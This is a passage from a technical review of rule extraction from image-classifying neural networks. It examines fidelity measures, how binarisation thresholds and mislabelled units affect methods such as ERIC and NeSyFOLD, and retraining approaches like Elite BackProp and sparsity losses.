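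The concepts in the explanation also changed, which matters more to someone reading it. With annotated, true-or-false concepts, the three most important for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation matched all scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each class across six versions of the explanation. Two versions shared a median of one concept for specific scenes and for groups of scenes, and two for indoor or outdoor. Some versions used slightly different lists of concepts, which lowers the overlap, but the two bedroom explanations used the same list.

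### Swapping the labels

Even after all these corrections, a wrong label does not lower fidelity, as with the bollard classifier. In ERIC's program, the crowd unit is LW and the grass unit is SG, and the computer runs "LW and not SG → street" whatever labels the reader sees. Swapping the labels "crowd" and "grass" throughout the program therefore leaves its fidelity unchanged.

The same holds for any rearrangement of the labels. The 33 labels in the road-scene program can be assigned to its 33 units in more than 10³⁶ ways, and every resulting program has the same fidelity, accuracy and size. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their rules approximate the network "regardless of what labels we assign". NeSyFOLD's interpreter likewise takes its truth values from the units, whether or not the rules have labels.

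*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) reports that systems that learn their concept detectors together with the rules often predict accurately with detectors that mix up unrelated concepts.

Wrong labels do harm when someone uses the rules for anything other than running them on the same units. Padalkar and colleagues suggest classifying a new kind of scene by writing a rule such as "beach ← sand, water" with existing units. This works only if the "sand" unit responds to sand, and the fidelity of the original program is not evidence that it does. The same applies to the clinician who chose units by their anatomical names.

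Researchers can make the agreement score depend on the labels by taking the truth values from annotations. They would set "crowd" to true when annotators have marked a crowd in the image, run the rules, and compare the result with the network's output. Swapping the labels "crowd" and "grass" would then change the score. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly fit explanations to annotated concepts, but they learn a new weighted sum rather than test an existing program. NeSyFOLD's labelling step already uses annotated images, so its users could run this test with little extra work.

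### How the surrogate changes the score

A fidelity score also depends on the model used to predict outputs from the explanation, which Kumar and Ahuja call a surrogate. They argue that poorly chosen surrogates have made many explanations look faithful. They study explanations that describe each class with a few directions (weighted combinations of units) and give each direction an importance.

They set three requirements. The surrogate should be simple, because a person reading the explanation has to do the same calculation mentally. It should use every part of the explanation, and the score should cover all classes. They found that two earlier measures, neither of which uses the importances, fail all three. The measure from ICE uses the directions to reconstruct the activations of the network's last hidden layer, then computes the output with the network's own final layer. The measure from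 ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network with about a million parameters to do the reconstruction.

The paper's own measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each direction in the image by its importance and adds up the results to get a surrogate score for each class. It then compares the surrogate scores for all classes with the network's, both before and after converting them to probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the network gives street, forest and desert probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, and the surrogate gives 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. Both rank street highest, but the error is (0.48 + 0.475 + 0.005)/2 = 0.48.

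To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja used explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The first consisted of the final layer's actual weights, so it was perfect. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and then its directions too. A sound measure should give worse scores after each replacement. The table shows the share of images with the same predicted class, followed by the probability error, for a ResNet-50 that recognises objects.

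| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.00 | 9.0%, 0.87 | 100%, 0.00 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.00 | 9.0%, 0.87 | 97.5%, 0.86 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3%, 0.88 | 97.6%, 0.13 | 1.3%, 0.88 |

ICE's measure did not change when the importances were random. ConceptSHAP's score was far better for the completely random explanation than for the perfect one, so it depended more on how the extra network's training turned out than on the explanation. SURF's error rose at each step, mostly at the first.

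The middle row shows that fidelity alone can be misleading. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the network's class for 97.5% of images, but its probabilities were almost as far off as those of a completely random explanation, and its ranking of the classes barely correlated with the network's (0.13).

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods, using five directions or groups of directions per class. Four of the methods matched the network's predicted class for at least about 99% of images, but their probability errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.63. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. This conclusion depends on requiring a match for all classes, and someone who needs only the predicted class could reasonably accept the four. SURF also works only at the network's final layer, where the network's own calculation is also a weighted sum.

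A rule program is its own surrogate, so it needs no extra network, and a person can follow it by hand. It therefore avoids the first two faults, but it still provides no scores for the other classes. It also shares a weakness with ICE's measure, because it relies on much of the original network. VGG16's 13 convolutional layers still turn the photograph into activations, and the rules replace only the layers after them.

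Rules that start closer to the output leave less of the network's computation to explain. In the extreme case, the conditions could be about the output neurons, such as "if the street neuron has the highest score, the class is street." A program made of such rules would have a fidelity of 1 but explain nothing. Fidelity scores for two rule programs are therefore comparable only if both programs start from the same layer.

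## What is lost when activations become true or false

ERIC and NeSyFOLD turn the 25,088 numbers that VGG16 passes to its dense layers into 512 true-or-false values before applying any rules. They lose information at three points. Reducing each feature map to one number discards the position of the unit's responses, the threshold discards their strength, and the rules replace the dense layers' calculation. A fidelity score combines all three losses, but improving a rule program requires knowing which is largest. Most of the evidence on that comes from experiments that did not involve rules.

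### Discarding position

These invented feature maps have only four numbers each, listed from top left to bottom right:

| Feature map | ERIC's norm (sum) | NeSyFOLD's norm (root of the summed squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 0, 0, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 6 |

Both norms give the first two maps the same activation, so a rule cannot depend on where in the photograph the crowd is. ERIC's sum also gives one strong response the same activation as four weak ones, while NeSyFOLD's norm gives the strong response twice as much. The pooling step before the norm also gives more weight to concentrated responses, reducing a block of 8, 0, 0, 0 to 8 and a block of 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, although both have the same sum.

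Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured the loss of position and the loss of strength separately. They trained a linear classifier to recognise objects in photographs from the outputs of each layer of an early ImageNet network, then repeated this with two reduced versions of those outputs. One replaced every positive number with 1 but kept its place in the feature map. The other kept only the largest number in each feature map. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 means that the classifier ranks every photograph with an object above every photograph without it.

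| Layer | All numbers | Zero or one at each position | Largest number per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 25.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 |
| Second convolutional | 45.3 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| Third convolutional | 50.7 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Fourth convolutional | 54.5 | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| Fifth convolutional | 65.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| First dense | 71.7 | 71.5 | – |
| Second dense | 74.1 | 73.7 | – |

Discarding position in the last convolutional layer lowered the score by 3.1 points. In the third and fourth layers it raised the score, perhaps because a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less. The result for the last convolutional layer was similar on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where accuracy fell from 43.2% to 41.5%. But when the task was to locate objects, the score dropped from 47.6 to 25.4.

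Position therefore seems to matter little for deciding whether a photograph shows a street or a forest. It could matter more for classes that differ in how their parts are arranged. ERIC and NeSyFOLD use norms rather than the largest value, so what they lose may differ somewhat.

### Discarding strength

Both methods set a separate threshold for each unit, based on its activations on the training images:

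ERIC: threshold = mean
NeSyFOLD: threshold = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the activations typically lie from their mean. Padalkar and colleagues treat 0.6 and 0.7 as adjustable settings but give only these values for their experiments.

Suppose a unit has activations of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 and 12 on ten training images. They add up to 40, so the mean is 4. Their squares add up to 320, so the standard deviation is √(320/10 − 4²) = 4. ERIC's threshold is therefore 4 and NeSyFOLD's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2. (In practice the activations would differ too, because the methods use different norms.)

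| Activation | ERIC (above 4) | NeSyFOLD (above 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | False | False |
| 5 | True | False |
| 6 | True | True |
| 10, 12 | True | True |

For the image with activation 5, the unit is true under one formula and false under the other. If a rule depends on this unit, the program may classify the image differently under the two formulas, even though the network has not changed. The images with activations 6 and 12 get the same value, although one activation is twice the other. NeSyFOLD's threshold also gives 5 the same value as 0 and the opposite value to 6.

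NeSyFOLD's threshold is stricter than a threshold set at the mean only if the unit's standard deviation is more than 4/7 of its mean, or about 57%. For a unit with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, NeSyFOLD's threshold is only 3.1. A unit that responds at a similar level to almost every image can therefore count as true on most of them.

In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, binarisation lowered performance by 4.8 points in the last convolutional layer but by less than half a point in the dense layers. The larger loss is a concern for rule extraction, which usually starts from the last convolutional layer. Binarisation was also much milder in these experiments than in a rule program. The cut-off was zero, which would make eight of the ten images above true. The binarised layer also kept a value for each unit at each of 36 positions, 9,216 in all, whereas a rule program gets one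 value per unit. Agrawal and colleagues did not report what happens when position and strength are both removed.

### The label and the rule describe different images

The ten activations illustrate the mismatch between the images used to name a unit and those on which a rule counts it as true. Imagine that the images at 12 and 10 show crowds, the one at 6 shows a bookshelf and the one at 5 shows a row of railings. Someone who names the unit from its two strongest images will call it "crowd". But ERIC counts the unit as true on all four images, and only two of them show a crowd.

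The imbalance is much greater on a real training set. Padalkar and colleagues used 4,000 training photographs per class, or 12,000 for three classes. A unit active on 40% of those photographs would be true for 4,800. If its label were chosen by looking at ten images, as Townsend and colleagues did, it would be based on about 0.2% of the images to which the rule applies it.

Agrawal and colleagues warned in 2014 that if a unit's top ten images are all cats, nobody yet knows how the unit responds to other cats. They tested how well single units in the last convolutional layer could pick out each of 20 kinds of object. Lowering the threshold far enough to include even a modest share of a class usually let in many images of other things. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had units that picked them out well. These results show that a unit's strongest images are a poor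 guide to which images exceed a lower threshold. They don't prove that units that picked out no class well have no accurate name, because a unit can respond to a consistent concept that is not one of the 20 classes.

A label's score can also hide the mismatch. Many scores need binarised activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to count a fixed share of inputs as active, such as the top 5%. They choose the share separately for each score, using the value that works best on a small set of units. Of the 12,000 photographs in the example, the top 5% is 600, but the rule would treat the unit as true on 4,800. The label could score excellently on the 600 and be wrong about most of the rest. Computing the score at the rule's own threshold would avoid this.

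Raising the threshold until it matches the label can make the negated condition less reliable. At a threshold of 8, the unit in the example is true only on the two images of crowds, so "crowd" is reliable. But "not crowd" is now true on an image with an activation of 6, and in another unit an activation of 6 might well come from a small crowd. A high threshold suits conditions that require a concept, and a low one suits conditions that exclude it. The road-scene rule needs both, since it requires a crowd and excludes grass. ERIC and NeSyFOLD allow each unit only one threshold, even if the unit appears in some rules with "not" and in others without it.

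Two groups have looked at images above the threshold. Padalkar and colleagues took test images that their rules classified correctly and found the true conditions in the rule that applied. They then checked by eye whether the labelled concept appeared in the unit's active area. This check is much more relevant than looking at the top ten images again, but it was lenient because one visible concept was enough when a label listed several. Agreement rose as the labels grew longer. The check also left out images that the rules misclassified, where misleading labels may be more common.

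*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) connects the label directly to the threshold. The method replaces parts of an image with random noise to find a small region whose removal makes the unit false, and checks that the unit stays true when only that region is visible. People then name what these regions have in common. One unit in a ResNet responded to both foxes' ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. The method still depends on which images people inspect, but each region at least explains why the unit crossed the threshold.

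### Replacing weighted sums with rules

A program can disagree with the network even if the true-or-false values contain enough information to determine the network's output, because dense layers add up evidence from many units and short rules approximate such sums poorly.

In an invented example, a network outputs "street" whenever at least five of its nine units are active. A single weighted sum can express this decision, with a weight of 1 for each unit and a threshold of 4.5. Expressing it as rules without exceptions takes 126 rules, one for each possible group of five units. A decision tree with a maximum depth of five checks at most five units per image, and these determine the output only if all five are active or all five are inactive. If each unit is active on half of the images, independently of the others, the best such tree agrees with the network on about 79% of images. Binarisation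 loses no information in this example, because the network uses only whether each unit is active.

Real networks are also sensitive to activations just below a threshold. Suppose a network outputs "street" when three activations add up to more than 10. It then outputs "street" for an image with activations of 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9, but not for one with 4.1, 0 and 0. If each activation counts as true only above 4, all three are false for the first image and one is true for the second.

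*Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which the original network was 99.11% accurate. Binarising the last layer of features without changing the classifier caused a large drop in accuracy, but retraining the classifier on the binary features brought accuracy back to 98.37%. Most of the loss therefore came from giving binary values to a classifier that had learned to use continuous ones. A rule learner avoids that part of the loss because it is also trained on the binary values. But handwritten digits are an easy task, and the retrained classifier used weighted sums, not short rules.

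Binarisation is a common explanation for the poor performance of rule programs. It probably contributes, but comparing only the network with the finished rules cannot show how much. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) attributes the loss to binarising units that training had not prepared for it, and Padalkar and colleagues also blame binarisation.

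Researchers could separate the losses by training simple classifiers to reproduce the network's classes from increasingly reduced inputs. The percentages here are invented:

| What the classifier receives | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Complete feature maps | 97% |
| One norm per unit | 95% |
| One true-or-false value per unit | 92% |
| One true-or-false value per unit, using rules only | 80% |

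In this case, discarding position lowers the score by two points, discarding strength lowers it by three, and restricting the classifier to rules lowers it by twelve, so a better threshold would help much less than a more flexible rule learner. Small differences between rows would mean little because each classifier also makes its own errors. The comparison needs no new images and no retraining of the original network.

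### ERIC's losses by layer, depth and class

Townsend and colleagues extracted programs from individual layers of VGG16 and from several layers at once, using trees of different depths. Averaged over all settings, the programs were about 15 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation images, so their fidelity averaged at most about 85%. At the best settings, the accuracy gap was about 10 points.

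Programs based on earlier layers lost more, perhaps partly because later layers already separate the classes to a large extent. Activation strength also carries more information at the very start of a network. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, binarisation removed 29% of the score in the first convolutional layer and between 5% and 7% in each of the other four. Because the losses in those four layers were similar, binarisation alone is unlikely to explain a steady decline across the later convolutional layers.

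The tree worked best at five levels. Each extra level lets a rule include one more unit, which would help with decisions like the one that depends on nine units, but it also divides the training images into smaller groups. The last conditions in a rule are then based on fewer images and are more likely to fit chance patterns.

Losses also grew with the number of layers chained together. In a chained program, the rule "crowd and not grass → street" takes its two values from other rules rather than from the network. Those rules predict each value from units in the previous layer. If each prediction is right on 90% of images and the errors are independent, both values are right on 81%. With five conditions, all five are right on 59%. Some of these errors don't change the final class, but each additional layer introduces more errors.

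The choice of classes mattered as much as any of these settings. The drop in validation accuracy ranged from 0.1 points for one combination of classes to 20.8 for another. Reporting a single combination could therefore make the same method look nearly perfect or rather poor. The combination of desert roads, forest roads and streets, which provides the rule about crowds and grass, is towards the low end, with a drop of 4.4 points on test images.

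### Why fidelity fell from two classes to ten

NeSyFOLD's fidelity fell from 0.93 to 0.46 when Padalkar and colleagues increased the number of room types from two to ten. They measured the drop over five runs but only conjectured about its causes. The table lists the fidelity scores alongside two possible causes.

| Images | Classes | Network accuracy | Units in the rules | Fidelity | Accuracy lost (points) |
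|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 97% | 16 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 96% | 16 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 94% | 28 | 0.85 | 10 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 89% | 32 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85% | 56 | 0.67 | 21 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 70% | 84 | 0.46 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 206 | 0.75 | 23 |

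Padalkar and colleagues suggest that binarisation loses more when there are more classes because more units have to represent them. NeSyFOLD binarises all 512 units however many classes there are, so this can only mean that more of those units carry information the rules need. The first six rows fit this explanation well, but the traffic signs do not. Their rules use 206 units, about two and a half times as many as the rules for ten kinds of room, yet their fidelity is much higher, so the number of units cannot be the whole explanation.

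Padalkar and colleagues add that the photographs of the ten rooms have fewer distinct edges, which makes it harder for even the network to learn good features. Traffic signs have crisp outlines, so their higher fidelity is consistent with this idea. But the paper reports no measurement of edges, and the two sets of images differ in many other ways. Signs follow standard designs meant to be easy to tell apart, whereas an office can look much like a home office or a conference room. The rules for signs also came from about 21,000 training images, while those for the ten rooms came from only about 4,000, the tenth of the training photographs that the network classified most confidently. Edges are also unlikely to explain the earlier drop from 0.93 to 0.67, because the added kitchens, dining rooms and living rooms are the same sort of photograph as the bathrooms and bedrooms.

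Within the six sets of scenes, the network's accuracy predicts fidelity better. Fidelity falls as accuracy falls, except for a difference of 0.01 between the top two rows. This may be because a network that is often wrong is also often undecided between two classes, so a small loss of information can change its output. But accuracy cannot explain the result for traffic signs, where the network is right 98% of the time and fidelity is only 0.75. Having more classes and having classes that are harder to tell apart probably both reduce fidelity, though seven datasets are too few to say how much each contributes.

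The thresholds could also play a part, because they depend on the mix of training images. A crowd unit might have an activation of 10 on every street image and 1 on everything else. If the threshold is the unit's mean activation, it is 4 with three equally common classes and 1.9 with ten. NeSyFOLD's threshold falls from about 5.4 to 3.0. Under both formulas, a new image with an activation of 3.5 would be false with three classes and true with ten. Adding classes can therefore make a unit true on weaker responses even if the unit does not change. Researchers could check for this effect by keeping the old thresholds when they add classes.

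A fair test of the idea about edges would be to compare ten kinds of traffic sign with ten kinds of room, using the same number of training images and networks of similar accuracy. Another test would be to blur the signs, retrain the network and check whether fidelity falls more than accuracy.

Results from Geng and colleagues make it harder to blame the number of classes alone. They binarised the last layer before the output in four networks that recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their logic-based classifiers gave the same class as the network on 62% to 72% of images, compared with NeSyFOLD's 46% for ten kinds of room. However, they had an easier starting point because they had only one weighted sum to replace. Their explanations were also long, averaging 567 conditions per class for the ResNet and 1,227 for the Swin Transformer. Rather than simply applying short rules, their method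 chooses a class by ranking the conditions by how often they were true for each class in training.

### Few studies vary the threshold

Padalkar and colleagues do not show how fidelity changes with values other than 0.6 and 0.7. Geng and colleagues use a different kind of threshold. For each unit, they find the class to which it contributes most. They then collect the correctly classified images of that class on which the unit contributed more than any other, and set the threshold at the unit's lowest activation on those images. A single unusual image can therefore determine a unit's threshold. Their networks, layers and classifiers also differ from those of ERIC and NeSyFOLD, so we can't tell which threshold is best by comparing fidelity scores.

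The most direct experiment on the cut-off comes from *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining* (2014) and did not involve rules. The paper describes small patches of indoor photographs with 4,096 activations each. It keeps only the k largest activations in each patch, sets the others to zero, and trains a classifier to recognise the scene. The columns show four values of k, from smallest to largest.

| Kept activations | Smallest k | Second | Third | Largest k |
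|---|---|---|---|---|
| With their strengths | 50.1% | 56.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| All set to 1 | 54.3% | 59.2% | 61.4% | 61.3% |

Using every activation at full strength gave 65.2% accuracy. The binary version's accuracy varied by seven points depending on the cut-off, which is more than the gap between its best result and 65.2%. For three of the four cut-offs, setting the activations that passed to 1 worked better than keeping their strengths. But this cut-off compares different units on the same patch, while ERIC and NeSyFOLD compare the same unit across different images.

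*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) reconstructs photographs from activations. In the first dense layer of AlexNet, the pattern of which activations were above zero contained almost all the information about the image. Switching off a random half of the activations before binarising made the reconstructions much worse, but switching off the weakest half did little harm. A threshold somewhat above zero may therefore lose little information in that layer. This result does not carry over to the last convolutional layer, where binarising loses more information.

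There is even less evidence on using more than two levels. *NeuroRule* (2017) groups each unit's activations into clusters and replaces every activation with the value of its cluster. It makes the clusters narrow enough to preserve the network's accuracy but wide enough that only a few remain. With the ten activations used earlier, the clusters might be 0 to 3, 5 to 6, and 10 to 12. A rule could then treat 6 and 12 differently, and a person could check a separate label for each level, but the set of rules would be longer. NeuroRule worked on database records with a very small network, so its success is little evidence that the method would work with 512 units and photographs.

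In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate a network that classifies graphs, such as molecules, using either discrete or continuous values. The model trained on continuous values imitated the network well, but the formulas extracted from it did not. When the model was trained on discrete values, the formulas matched the network more than twice as well. A high fidelity score for a continuous model therefore doesn't guarantee that the logical rules extracted from it are faithful to the network.

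Anyone who extracts a rule program could test how the choice of threshold affects it with little extra work. The activations are already on disk, so trying ten thresholds means rebuilding the table of true-or-false values and running the rule learner ten times. If different units appear in the rules each time, the explanation is unstable, even if fidelity barely changes.

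## Reducing the loss from discretisation

Thresholding a unit's activations loses little information if they are close to one of two values. Some researchers therefore retrain the network until its units behave almost like true-or-false conditions. Others keep the convolutional layers unchanged and allow more flexible conditions in the rules, such as weighted sums of activations. Retraining gives short rules with high fidelity, but they describe the retrained network rather than the original. Rules with flexible conditions can stay closer to the original network but are harder to read.

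### Elite BackProp

Networks often contain several units that respond to the same thing, which makes rules longer. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, retrained VGG16 with a penalty that ties each class to a few strongly active units. During training, they keep a running total of each unit's activation on the images of each class. The K units with the highest totals are the elite of that class and incur no penalty. Every other unit adds to the loss when it is active on an image of the class:

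penalty = activation × (the unit's total ÷ the total of the weakest elite unit)

Suppose K is 2 and four units have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "street". On a new street image, an activation of 2 in the third unit adds 2 × 60/80 = 1.5 to the penalty, and the same activation in the fourth adds 2 × 8/80 = 0.2. The penalty is therefore heaviest for units ranked just below the top K.

Kasioumis and colleagues counted a unit as active if its activation was more than one standard deviation above its mean. They then trained a decision tree to reproduce the network's output on three kinds of road and six kinds of animal.

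| | Roads, ordinary training | Roads, Elite BackProp | Animals, ordinary training | Animals, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 87.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Fidelity | 82.4% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Units in the rules | 44 | 12 | 54 | 26 |
| Rules | 56 | 36 | 63 | 32 |

Making units less active in general does not explain the whole improvement. On the road images, a method that keeps every unit's average activation low, whatever the class, made the network about as sparse but reached only 84.4% fidelity. On the animal images, however, keeping only the strongest activations in the layer gave 71.2% fidelity, close to Elite BackProp's score, though the rules used 48 units.

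*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* credits this kind of sparsity with reducing the information lost in binarisation, but the evidence from NeSyFOLD is weaker than this suggests. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* reports results for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp on the seven datasets from the original NeSyFOLD experiments. The average program shrank from 120 conditions to 36, but average fidelity rose only from 78% to 80%, and most of that rise came from the traffic-sign images.

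### Training units towards 0 and 1

Elite BackProp makes most units inactive for a given class, but it doesn't make the remaining activations any closer to two values. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues designed a sparsity loss that does. It has seven steps:

1. Assign K units of the last convolutional layer to each class. K is 5 for the sets with two or three classes and 20 for ten kinds of room and for traffic signs.
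2. Set each unit's threshold with NeSyFOLD's formula.
3. For each image and each unit, subtract the threshold from the norm of the feature map to get a difference d.
4. Convert d to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, s = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ).
5. Set the unit's target to 1 if it belongs to the image's class, and to 0 otherwise.
6. Compute −log s if the target is 1 and −log(1 − s) if it is 0, and average the results over all units and images.
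7. Multiply the average by 5 and add the ordinary classification loss.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 5.2 and a norm of 7.2, so d is 2 and s is 0.88. The unit contributes 0.13 to the average if it belongs to the image's class and 2.13 if it doesn't. Training therefore raises the norm further above the threshold in the first case and lowers it below the threshold in the second.

After training, the researchers round s to 0 or 1. It rounds to 1 exactly when the norm exceeds the threshold. This is the same binarisation that NeSyFOLD uses, but the retrained network should produce fewer norms near the threshold.

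They compared five strategies, all starting from a VGG16 trained on ImageNet:

- Late start (TS1 in the paper) trains the network normally for 50 passes through the images. It then assigns each class its most active units and adds the sparsity loss for another 50 passes.
- Early start (TS2) assigns the most active units before retraining and uses the sparsity loss throughout.
- Random units (TS3) does the same with randomly chosen units.
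- No classification loss (TS4) uses random units and trains on the sparsity loss alone.
- No thresholds (TS5) uses random units and skips the subtraction in step 3.

The figures are averages over the seven datasets:

| Strategy | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp, for comparison | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Late start | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
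| Early start | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Random units | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| No classification loss | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| No thresholds | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

The average accuracy gap between the network and its rules fell from 12 points with Elite BackProp to about 3 with an early start or random units. With random units, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network on all the sets with two or three classes, but still 10 points less accurate on five kinds of room and 8 points less on ten kinds. Fidelity on the ten kinds of room rose from 49% to 63%, so the rules still disagreed with the network on more than a third of the images.

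Surprisingly, random units did better than carefully chosen ones. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not reveal which units suit the sparsity loss. Overlap may also contribute, since some of the most active units for bathrooms may also be among the most active for bedrooms. Two random sets of five units out of 512 share a unit only about 5% of the time.

The strategy without thresholds failed because a norm is never negative. Without the subtraction, s cannot fall below 0.5, so inactive units are hard to distinguish from active ones. On ten kinds of room, the network's accuracy dropped to 21% and the rules' accuracy to 8%.

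### Accurate rules for a network that cannot classify

Without the classification loss, nothing trained the dense layers to recognise the classes, so the network's accuracy was at chance on every dataset (50% for two classes, 33% for three and 10% for ten). Yet the rules averaged 79% accuracy, slightly more than with Elite BackProp, and used fewer than half as many conditions.

This was possible because the sparsity loss uses the class labels as its targets. The convolutional units learned the classes from those targets, and the rule learner then found the units that matched each class. Neither step used the network's own output, and fidelity was 24%, about what two unrelated classifiers would reach by chance. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these rules form a separate model that does not follow the network, and recommend the strategy when a short program matters most. Judged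 only by accuracy and the number of conditions, the rules would seem a better explanation than those from Elite BackProp.

With the classification loss, the rules follow the network's predictions. For bathrooms and bedrooms with random units, the network was 97% accurate and the rules were 98% accurate. The rules agreed with the network on 98% of images (their fidelity), whereas two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 95%.

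### Class detectors with object names

The target in step 5 depends only on the image's class. A unit assigned to bathrooms has a target of 1 for every bathroom photograph, including those that show only a shower, and a target of 0 for every other photograph, including those that show a toilet. If training succeeds completely, the unit detects bathrooms.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues looked at the three images that most activated the leading unit for each class. They found toilets and sinks for bathrooms, beds for bedrooms, and stoves and cabinets for kitchens, even when they trained the network without the classification loss. They conclude that the sparsity loss alone teaches units meaningful concepts. But these images cannot show whether a unit detects toilets or bathrooms, because a bathroom detector would also respond most strongly to bathrooms, and most bathroom photographs show a toilet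 or a sink.

Suppose a unit labelled "toilet" is active on all of 100 bathroom photographs and on nothing else, but a toilet is visible in only 70 of them. If the network also classifies all 100 as bathrooms, the rule "toilet → bathroom" matches its output perfectly, even though the rule treats "toilet" as true for 30 photographs without one. Testing the unit on bathrooms without toilets, and on toilets in showrooms or on building sites, would reveal the error.

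Correcting the name makes the rule accurate but almost uninformative, since it becomes "bathroom detector → bathroom". The convolutional layers have already done nearly all of the classification, and the rules don't describe how they did it.

For the traffic signs, assigning 20 units to each of 43 classes takes 860 assignments, but the layer has only 512 units, so some units must be assigned to more than one class. When the assignment is random, the loss trains each of these units to respond to an arbitrary group of signs, which may have no concept in common.

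### Which network the rules explain

Retraining can change what a unit responds to. Kasioumis and colleagues show one unit that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before retraining and only to trees afterwards, and another that responded to traffic signs and trees before and only to traffic signs afterwards. The new labels would be incomplete for the original network. The success of random assignment is even stronger evidence of this change, because if training can turn five arbitrary units into bathroom detectors, we can infer little from their new labels about what they detected before.

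The fidelity scores for these methods measure how closely the rules match the retrained network. The retrained network may behave differently from the original even if their accuracy is similar, because two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images. Comparing the rules directly with the original network would take no further training. High agreement would support the agreement claim for the original network, but not the use claim, since the units have changed.

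This matters less to someone who can choose which network to deploy. They can use the retrained network, or replace its dense layers with the rules. If they replace the layers, the rules become the last step of the classifier, and only the rules' labels need testing. An auditor who has to explain a network already in use does not have these options.

Building discretisation into a network can also make it less accurate. In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose hidden layers output only positive or negative signs. Binarising the last hidden layer of such a network did not reduce its accuracy on three sets of small greyscale images, because the output layer already used only the signs. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network was 65.4% accurate, compared with 91.1% for one with binary weights and continuous activations.

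Chan and colleagues also used logical clauses to predict each of the 256 signs in the last hidden layer from pixel brightness. On handwritten Japanese characters, feeding the predicted signs to the output layer lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 58.8%. All of this loss came from the clauses, not from binarising the layer. Using more brightness levels did not help on photographs of house numbers, where the clauses predicted 87.5% of the signs correctly with one threshold per pixel value and 83.0% with a four-bit code. However, the four-bit code gave the clauses four times as many inputs with the same amount of training, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from finer levels.

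### Thresholds for each class

The least disruptive option is to keep the original network and the true-or-false conditions but choose the thresholds more carefully. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) selects the most important units for each class and searches for the best threshold for each unit. *VisionLogic* (2025) also fits thresholds separately for each class. A unit can then have a low threshold in one class's rules and a high one in another's, which ERIC and NeSyFOLD do not allow. But the label "crowd" then stands for different conditions in different rules, so it needs checking at each threshold.

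### Decision trees that use weighted sums

ERIC's decision tree tests one unit at a time. An oblique decision tree tests a weighted sum of activations at each node, for example:

0.8 × crowd + 0.5 × house front − 0.9 × grass > 0

The activations keep their magnitudes, and one test can combine evidence from many units. The earlier five-of-nine example, which needed 126 rules, takes one such test.

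*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) used such trees to imitate a network's dense layers. The training algorithm starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights, then improves the nodes in turn. For each image that reaches a node, it finds which branch would lead to the better result given the rest of the tree. It then fits the node's weights to predict that branch, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If all of a node's weights reach zero, the algorithm removes the node.

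Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, applied the method to LeNet-5, a small network, and Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags. The last convolutional layer has 16 units with 25 positions each. The tree takes each of the 400 activations as a separate input, so it keeps the position of each activation as well as its strength.

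| Tree | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 11.7% | 11 tests with 1,298 weights |
| Single activations, same algorithm | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| Single activations, standard algorithm | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |

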